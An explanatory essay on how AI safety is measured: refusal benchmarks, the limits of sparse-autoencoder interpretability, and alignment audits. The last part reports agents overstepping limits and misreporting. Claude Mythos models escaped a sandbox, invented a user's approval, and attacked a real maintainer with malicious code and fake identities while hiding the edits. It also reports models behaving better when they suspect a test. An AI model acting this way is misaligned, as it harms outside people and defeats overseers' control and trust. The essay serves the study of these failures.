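HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford, averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of them appear to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found that almost every model passed almost every item on three of these four, so the scores hardly distinguished between current models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average pass rate was 67 percent. The researchers ran two tests on 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench prompts.

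The first test checked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which prompts. In a basic version of item response theory, a method from educational testing, each model has a tendency *θ*, and each prompt has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model has an even chance of passing a prompt when *θ* equals *b*. A prompt with a steeper slope separates strong refusers from weak ones more sharply. The researchers fitted several such formulas to 80 percent of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best formula with one tendency per model had a prediction error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 when each model had separate tendencies for direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

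Models with the same total score can behave very differently. Suppose a test has 300 dangerous requests and 100 requests for copyrighted text. One model refuses 270 of the dangerous requests and 30 of the copyright requests, and a second refuses 210 and 90. Both score 75 percent, but the second complies with three times as many dangerous requests.

Much of the improvement in prediction seems to come from the copyright prompts. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. Without those prompts, using two tendencies instead of one reduced the error only from 0.293 to 0.278. The improvement was consistent, and Stewart and colleagues still treat it as evidence against using a single score, but one refusal score may be a tolerable approximation for dangerous requests alone.

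The second test compared developers, using 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. If a prompt measures only the tendency to refuse, models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass it, whoever made them. The researchers found 13 prompts for which this was not true. When they matched models separately within each type of request, they found only one. Most of the apparent differences between developers may therefore come from adding different behaviors together. The researchers warn that the matching could also have hidden real differences, because they used the same prompts to match the models and to compare them.

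### From a refusal rate to harm

Even a sound refusal score measures harm to people only indirectly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Only 38 percent grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 68 percent relied on single-turn prompts, although a person seeking dangerous help can keep trying over many messages. 81 percent covered only risks their designers had specified in advance, so a score on one of these benchmarks does not measure overall safety.

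Most of the benchmarks, 79 percent, relied on pass or fail rates, which say nothing about how common or serious each failure would be in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for how common each kind of request is:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those about sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these topics made up 0.05 percent and 5.93 percent of queries. The formula gives about 11 exposures per million queries for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content, so a sevenfold difference in failure rates becomes an 800-fold difference in exposure. (The review's own table gives about 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't match its inputs.)

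The formula assumes that real queries resemble the test prompts. Many real questions about sex are harmless, so 9,000 is probably far too high. One bad answer about self-harm could also do more damage than thousands of crude stories. Still, the calculation shows why a refusal rate alone doesn't measure the amount of harm.

### Single tries and repeated tries

An average score can also hide how consistently a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests basic abilities rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety benchmarks. Its benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants.

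The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then required four correct answers to each of the four variants in a group, or 16 in a row. The same five models passed an average of 86 percent of the groups.

Some drop was inevitable, because a model with an independent 3 percent chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. The best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, got nearly every question either always right or always wrong, so its score of 92 percent mostly reflects a few questions it consistently missed rather than erratic answers.

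These figures probably understate how reliable the models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Human testers also made mistakes, answering 91 percent of the original questions correctly on one try, but the researchers didn't measure how consistent they would be over repeated tries.

The difference between erratic errors and blind spots matters for safety because someone who wants harmful help can ask again. A model that refuses 97 percent of harmful requests on a single try could have either kind of error. If its failures are random, a person who asks 16 times has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it always fails on certain wordings and never on others, repeating a refused request won't work, but rewording it may.

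### Answers and actions

Companies increasingly deploy language models as agents, which use tools and act on a person's behalf. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what an agent would do in them. Relying on the answers assumes that the model will still act as it answered once software gives it tools, memory and help with planning. It also assumes that an agent will behave similarly in all the situations the questions didn't describe.

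In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent might learn of the replacement from one email among others about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would list its options or point out that one of them was wrong. The agent would also act over many steps, some of which might look harmless on their own.

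The best evidence cited comes from direct comparisons of models in chat and as agents. In some experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when running as agents. In another, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The cited findings that tools and planning software make models more capable are weaker support, because a more capable agent could still act as the model said it would.

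Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Even inexact questionnaires could help a buyer choose between models if the models that give the worst answers also tend to behave worst as agents. Researchers can test behavior more directly by placing agents in simulated situations, though those tests also have problems.

### The case for benchmarks

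*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes benchmarks as indispensable despite similar criticisms. Without shared tests, each company could pick its own questions, and nobody could compare the results. Companies can still choose what to submit. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. That practice is a selection error. But when a benchmark is public, outsiders can run it on the released model and check the reported score.

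Benchmarks can also warn of a problem before it causes harm. Ren's results, for example, suggested that more capable chat models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Even a saturated test can give a warning. If models normally refuse 93 percent of simple harmful requests and a new one refuses 70 percent, its developer has good reason to delay the release.

Some benchmarks do isolate a specific property. A model can get a high refusal score by refusing almost everything, so researchers created separate over-refusal benchmarks, which count how often a model turns down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. A developer who improves both has done more than make the model more cautious. Scores on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, also agreed much better with other over-refusal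 benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so greater general capability is unlikely to explain a gain.

Developers can avoid much of the confusion between safety and capability by testing the same model before and after a single change in its training. Welch's team accepted five-year survival within a randomized trial for a similar reason, because both groups are compared from the same starting point. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule like this would last. In earlier work on how well image-recognition models handle distorted pictures, researchers proposed measures that controlled for capability but later drifted back to measures that didn't.

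## AI interpretability: reconstruction scores and useful understanding

Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model because benchmarks, which grade only what the model writes, can't show why it wrote it. They hope to learn which concepts the model uses, and eventually to catch a model that is only pretending to be aligned. From late 2023, much of this work went into one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Researchers judged new versions of it mainly by technical scores that they could calculate without using the tool for anything practical.

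### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list. The patterns overlap, but this causes little interference because only a few concepts are present at a time.

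A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these patterns. It has a dictionary of features, often tens of thousands of them, each with its own pattern. The encoder sets how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds up the active patterns to rebuild the activations. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic quantity that training minimizes:

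loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (sum of feature strengths)

Here *x* is the original activations and *x̂* is the rebuilt version, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by *λ*, is a sparsity penalty that discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4.2), and the dictionary has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, at strengths 3 and 4.2, rebuild the activations perfectly. If *λ* is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 0.72. The third feature alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), which has a small error but a lower loss of 0.04 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.54. Training therefore favors the single feature. Researchers hope such a feature will stand for something a person would recognize, and early autoencoders found features for legal language and DNA sequences.

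### Three convenient scores

The target outcome is to find, predict or change a model's behavior better than simpler methods can. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's dictionary against one. They relied on three surrogates instead.

The most common measure was reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which compares how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations when they use the same average number of features at a time. Karvonen and colleagues note that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could get a perfect score by storing a separate feature for every set of activations, without explaining anything.

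Another score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

If a model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt activations, the score is (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 95 percent. A noticeably worse model can still score well because replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage.

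Automated ratings measure how explainable the features are. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. A judge then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and its accuracy is the rating. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a simple average of these ratings can mislead. An autoencoder would get a high average if it had thousands of features that each detect one pair of words, plus a few incomprehensible ones that do nearly all the reconstruction. The team therefore recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

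### When sparsity distorts the features

The sparsity penalty can make features worse. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so a passage about pigs activates both. Training can reduce the number of active features by building the mammal pattern into the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive for pigs. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity is better, but anyone who uses the mammal feature to find mammals will miss the pigs. This problem, called feature absorption, is an example of Goodhart's law.

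Karvonen's team tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, including absorption. One test checked whether changing a few features could make a model believe that Paris is in Japan without changing its belief that Parisians speak French. The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading designs but scored best on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated ratings but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate, so anyone relying on the usual scores would often have chosen the wrong autoencoder.

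### Comparisons with simpler methods

*EIS XIII*, a 2024 commentary, argued that Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders relied on attractive examples and had not shown that they could compete with other methods at diagnosing and debugging models. Two large comparisons in early 2025 tested whether sparse autoencoders could compete at detecting concepts and steering models.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of the input from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. Some probes used an autoencoder's features, and others used the raw activations with standard methods such as logistic regression. To simulate a practitioner's choice, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured how it did on separate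 test data.

Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered average performance. The probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce or imbalanced, where ready-made concepts ought to help most. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

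The result also depended on how much effort the researchers put into the simpler methods. Anthropic had reported a small advantage for autoencoders on one dataset, using features from the whole text instead of only its last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks that autoencoders won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When they let the simpler methods use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7 percent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had been "initially tricked by promising results" several times in this way.

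They also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored better on reconstruction, but their probes were only slightly better, and chance could explain that difference. This comparison is the closest match to medicine's trial-level test because it tests whether improving the surrogate improves the result. With eight designs and noisy scores, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

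*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used two of Google's small Gemma models to compare methods for detecting 500 concepts and for steering, which means making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. An AI judge scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was low if any of the three was low.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
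|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Using labeled examples to choose the feature raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of its poor detection therefore came from inaccurate descriptions of the features, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But the features chosen this way were no better for steering, and counting words worked about as well for detection.

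### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith's team chose a task with obvious safety value, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks and tested them on requests disguised with others. They expected probes that used only a few meaningful autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Probes using about 20 of these features did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones, where an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

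A linear probe also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests when it used rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The autoencoders had evidently discarded some information about harmful intent. Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of this kind of loss because it measures how much information is missing, regardless of whether that information matters.

In March 2025 the team announced that it would make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers, later explained that the decision was based on more than the probing result. Other practical tests had also failed, problems such as absorption had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. The team still expected sparse autoencoders to have uses, but advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity.

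### Good ratings for random networks

A high explainability rating does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned, because a model that has learned nothing can get a similar rating. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the ratings were about as good as for the trained version. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for small models.

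A random network can still pass along information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Features from the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while those from random networks did not. So the autoencoders probably found different things in the two kinds of network, but the ratings did not show this difference. The ratings are a poor measure of learned computation, even if they measure ease of description well.

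Explainable features aren't necessarily useful for steering either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between autoencoders' interpretability and their usefulness for steering. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether the autoencoders had learned those features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features,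 which is worrying if the concepts that matter for safety are rare.

The same researchers also trained autoencoders on real models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for explainability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because features in one restricted version still had considerable room to learn. Each feature's pattern had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that start.

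### The case for sparse autoencoders

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to the DeepMind team that probing was the wrong test. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat an ordinary probe, because the probe is trained on labeled examples of exactly what it has to detect. Nanda answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the autoencoders had missed the right concept. Marks is right that the test can't measure the quality of the dictionary, though it does show that the dictionary was not much help with a task people want done.

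Marks sees more promise where nobody has the labeled examples a probe needs. In one earlier experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues identified the features related to gender and removed them, without any data that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the experiment less impressive, but maintained that harder cases would have no such shortcut.

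The features have also helped researchers find flaws in their datasets that they weren't looking for. Smith's team noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmless requests from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before comparing the probes, which probably helped the linear probe and made the comparison understate how useful the autoencoders had been. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and by majority vote about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong.

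Simpler methods could often do this too. Logistic regression also exposed the grammar errors, and in an auditing exercise to find a flaw planted in a model, searching the model's training data by meaning was a strong alternative to using features. An autoencoder's remaining advantage is that it gives researchers many separate clues without requiring them to decide first what to look for.

Some failures may also come from the way researchers train autoencoders or label their features. In Korznikov's simplest artificial test, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while a closely related design recovered almost none. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features by matching them to topic tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features scored close to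 LoRA's result in *AxBench* but remained below prompting. However, LoRA had been tested on different concepts, and the new ones may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on those in *AxBench*. The study shows that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders, but it doesn't show that they have caught up with LoRA.

### Checking the measures

Researchers now have better tests for claims about autoencoders, including tests that use strong simple alternatives, random networks and artificial data with known answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recovering true features, explaining them and using them as separate questions.

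The newer measures need checking as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to build. Two of them delete features and check whether this removes one concept from a classifier without disturbing others. When the tests deleted 500 features at a time, both scores got worse during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either measure to evaluate autoencoders. The Matryoshka design had led on both, so the evidence that it is better than other designs is now weaker.

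The most reliable measure in the audit was a probing test based on Kantamneni's 113 tasks, but it had limited ability to separate close variants of one design, the comparison researchers make most often. On several other measures, when the same four variants were retrained from three random starting points, a different variant scored best each time. None of the quality measures distinguished autoencoders as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error, which helps explain why researchers relied on it for so long.

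## AI alignment tests and conduct outside them

Alignment researchers can also test a model's conduct directly, by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and recording what it does. Developers run many of these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In the summer of 2026, it became possible to compare one model's results with its conduct in a test that gave it access to real people over the internet.

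### How an automated audit works

Running an untested agent on real computers would be dangerous, so most tests of agents are simulations. One AI model, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario and plays everything in it except the model under test. For example, it writes the user's messages and invents a plausible result when the tested model opens a file or runs a command. Afterward, a model checks the transcript for deception, rule-breaking and other misconduct. Petri, an open-source tool from the American company Anthropic, works roughly this way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, used it for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

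Simulations harm nobody and let researchers repeat a rare situation hundreds of times. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Its experts read hundreds or thousands of these transcripts.

Developers summarize the results as rates and average scores, which depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose an audit has 990 everyday scenarios and 10 in which a difficult task seems impossible without breaking a rule. Model A misbehaves in 1 percent of each kind, while Model B misbehaves in 0.5 percent of the everyday scenarios and 40 percent of the difficult ones. B's overall rate is about 0.9 percent, so it ranks as better aligned than A, although it is much more dangerous when given a difficult task.

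### Mythos Preview: the best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the company described the model as its best-aligned so far, "by a significant margin", on nearly everything it could measure. The company also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

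Anthropic explained this with a comparison to mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced one for harder climbs and follow that guide to more dangerous places. The extra danger can outweigh the extra care. In the same way, the expected harm from a model depends on more than how often it misbehaves:

expected harm = misbehavior per task × number of tasks × harm per misbehavior

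Suppose an older model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and people give it a million tasks, resulting in 100 incidents. A newer model misbehaves once in 50,000 tasks, but people give it five million, which also results in 100 incidents. If the newer model's greater capability makes each incident ten times as damaging, the total harm is ten times greater, even though its alignment score is five times better.

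A good score on an alignment test can increase the risk that the test is supposed to measure, if it leads people to trust the model more. Anthropic reported that because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, its staff used it more widely and often gave it more access and less supervision than earlier models.

The card described several serious incidents, all involving versions of the model from before its final training. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In a few other cases, which made up less than 0.001 percent of interactions, the model broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic saw no clear case of this in the final version.

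The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving agents wider access inside the company. The most concerning behavior emerged only later, during monitored use by staff rather than in formal testing.

### The Mythos 5 system card

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, published on June 9, ranked the model slightly behind Mythos Preview, about level with Claude Opus 4.8, and ahead of all the company's other earlier models. In audits with Petri, Mythos 5 also did better than other companies' leading models.

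Some of Mythos 5's detailed results were worse than its predecessors'. As a coding agent without extra safeguards, it refused 90.3 percent of malicious requests, compared with 95.2 percent for Opus 4.8 and 95.4 percent for Mythos Preview. But it completed 99.6 percent of permitted requests, more than either predecessor.

Anthropic also monitored most of the model's use inside the company. In less than 0.01 percent of responses, the model got around a restriction to finish a task. Fabrications that could affect security were similarly rare. In one, the model invented a message in which a user approved a change to an experiment, then made the change. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception in this monitoring.

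Small risks add up over a long task, just as they do when someone repeats a harmful request. If a task takes 1,000 completions and each carries an independent 0.01 percent risk of failure, almost one task in ten would include at least one failure. The real share should be lower, since the measured rate was below 0.01 percent and failures probably cluster, but a rate per response is still a poor guide to an agent's conduct over a long task.

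The card warned that Mythos 5 would occasionally take reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, "at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8". The model sometimes probed the limits of a secured environment when the task didn't require it. In some cases, its internal activations indicated that it was registering its actions as violations while it carried them out.

### The July 2026 cyber test

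UK AISI also measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a common kind of exercise in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

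In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

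UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off-limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake. The mistake can't fully explain the unsanctioned behavior, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

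Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

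### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken a real person for a character, the problem might have been poor judgment more than a willingness to do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the attack with better information.

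On a long task, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, simulating the results of its actions, or asked it questions about the maintainer.

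After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The extra information changed the model's answers much more than its actions, which is the gap Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warned about when they argued against judging agents by questionnaires.

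The model often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although 2026 was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack continue, and called this "motivated reasoning".

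Some of that imbalance was to be expected, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a true conclusion are more likely to be sound. A better reason to suspect bias is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often continued the attack under conditions where they answered that it would harm a real person. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. The other models started from Mythos 5's summary, partway through an attack they hadn't planned, so the replays are weak evidence about whether they would have begun one themselves.

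### One hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
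|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

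The two scores of zero probably mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have gone ahead. The rate rose across OpenAI's more capable models, from 0 to 7 to 32 percent. A low score on this test, like a high WMDP score, can come from a lack of ability.

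The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably also too low, because its reasoning was so long that it ran out of space in 153 of 200 runs.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. It can raise or lower a score. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no real victim, so its score will overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its score of 32 percent hard to interpret.

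A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. For example, a model might attack in 40 percent of runs when it suspects nothing and never attack when it suspects a test. If its suspicion rises from 10 to 90 percent of runs, its measured attack rate falls from 36 to 4 percent. The model has become better at spotting tests, but it still attacks in 40 percent of the runs in which it suspects nothing. Trials of amyloid drugs have a related weakness, since patients whose brains swell can guess that they are on the real drug.

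In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterward what the scenario was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Newer Claude models attacked far less and were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. In the replays, too, the researchers thought Opus 5.5 might have behaved well partly because it suspected a test, since models that voiced that suspicion generally didn't attack.

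Models can suspect they are being tested without writing it down, so looking only at runs with no stated suspicion may still include some in which the model was suspicious. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29 percent of Mythos Preview's transcripts from behavioral testing.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic checked more directly by altering the model's internal activations to reduce its awareness of being tested. The model's behavior didn't change dramatically. The company concluded that this awareness was unlikely to be hiding serious misconduct, but limited this conclusion to "the kinds of setting that our testing focuses on".

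### Better training or better test-taking?

Anthropic and UK AISI published their analyses of the July incident on the same day in October. Both found that newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training as a possible reason, while UK AISI said it couldn't rule out that the newer models had recognized the test.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from its investigation of four incidents in its own cyber tests, separate from UK AISI's. In one of these, Mythos 5 had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

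Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test left out of the training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different models, because the company changed the training and then measured the result. It shows that training can help with one cause of the problem, but not how much of the fall in attacks came from training. A model might also recognize the biased-reasoning test as a test.

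The size of the improvement also depends on who built the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. In UK AISI's scenarios, the rates were 60 percent for Mythos 5, 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. The tests counted somewhat different things, but a model that misbehaves about 30 percent of the time in one simulation and 1 percent in another doesn't have a single rate of misbehavior. Mythos 5 did worst of the three in both tests.

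Anthropic was cautious about its own figures. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such behavior as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also said that a real person was simulated. That seems right, though how often the models act harmfully in real situations remains unknown.

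Training and test recognition may both have contributed, and current tests can't separate their effects. More realistic tests would help. UK AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, partly to make tests harder to recognize.

### What the audit missed

A close reader of the June card would have known that Mythos 5 sometimes broke rules to finish a task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. They would have had little reason to expect the gap in UK AISI's scenarios, 60 percent for Mythos 5 against 8 percent for Opus 4.8, even allowing for Opus 4.8's shortened runs. The card's overall ranking put the two models about level. It averaged many kinds of conduct, which hid a large difference in one of them, as in the example of models A and B.

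Anthropic wrote of its own incidents that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This was a boundary error, and evaluation awareness probably contributed little. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 seldom voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test, and it attacked in most of them. An ordinary simulation of the missing kind of exercise would probably have exposed the problem.

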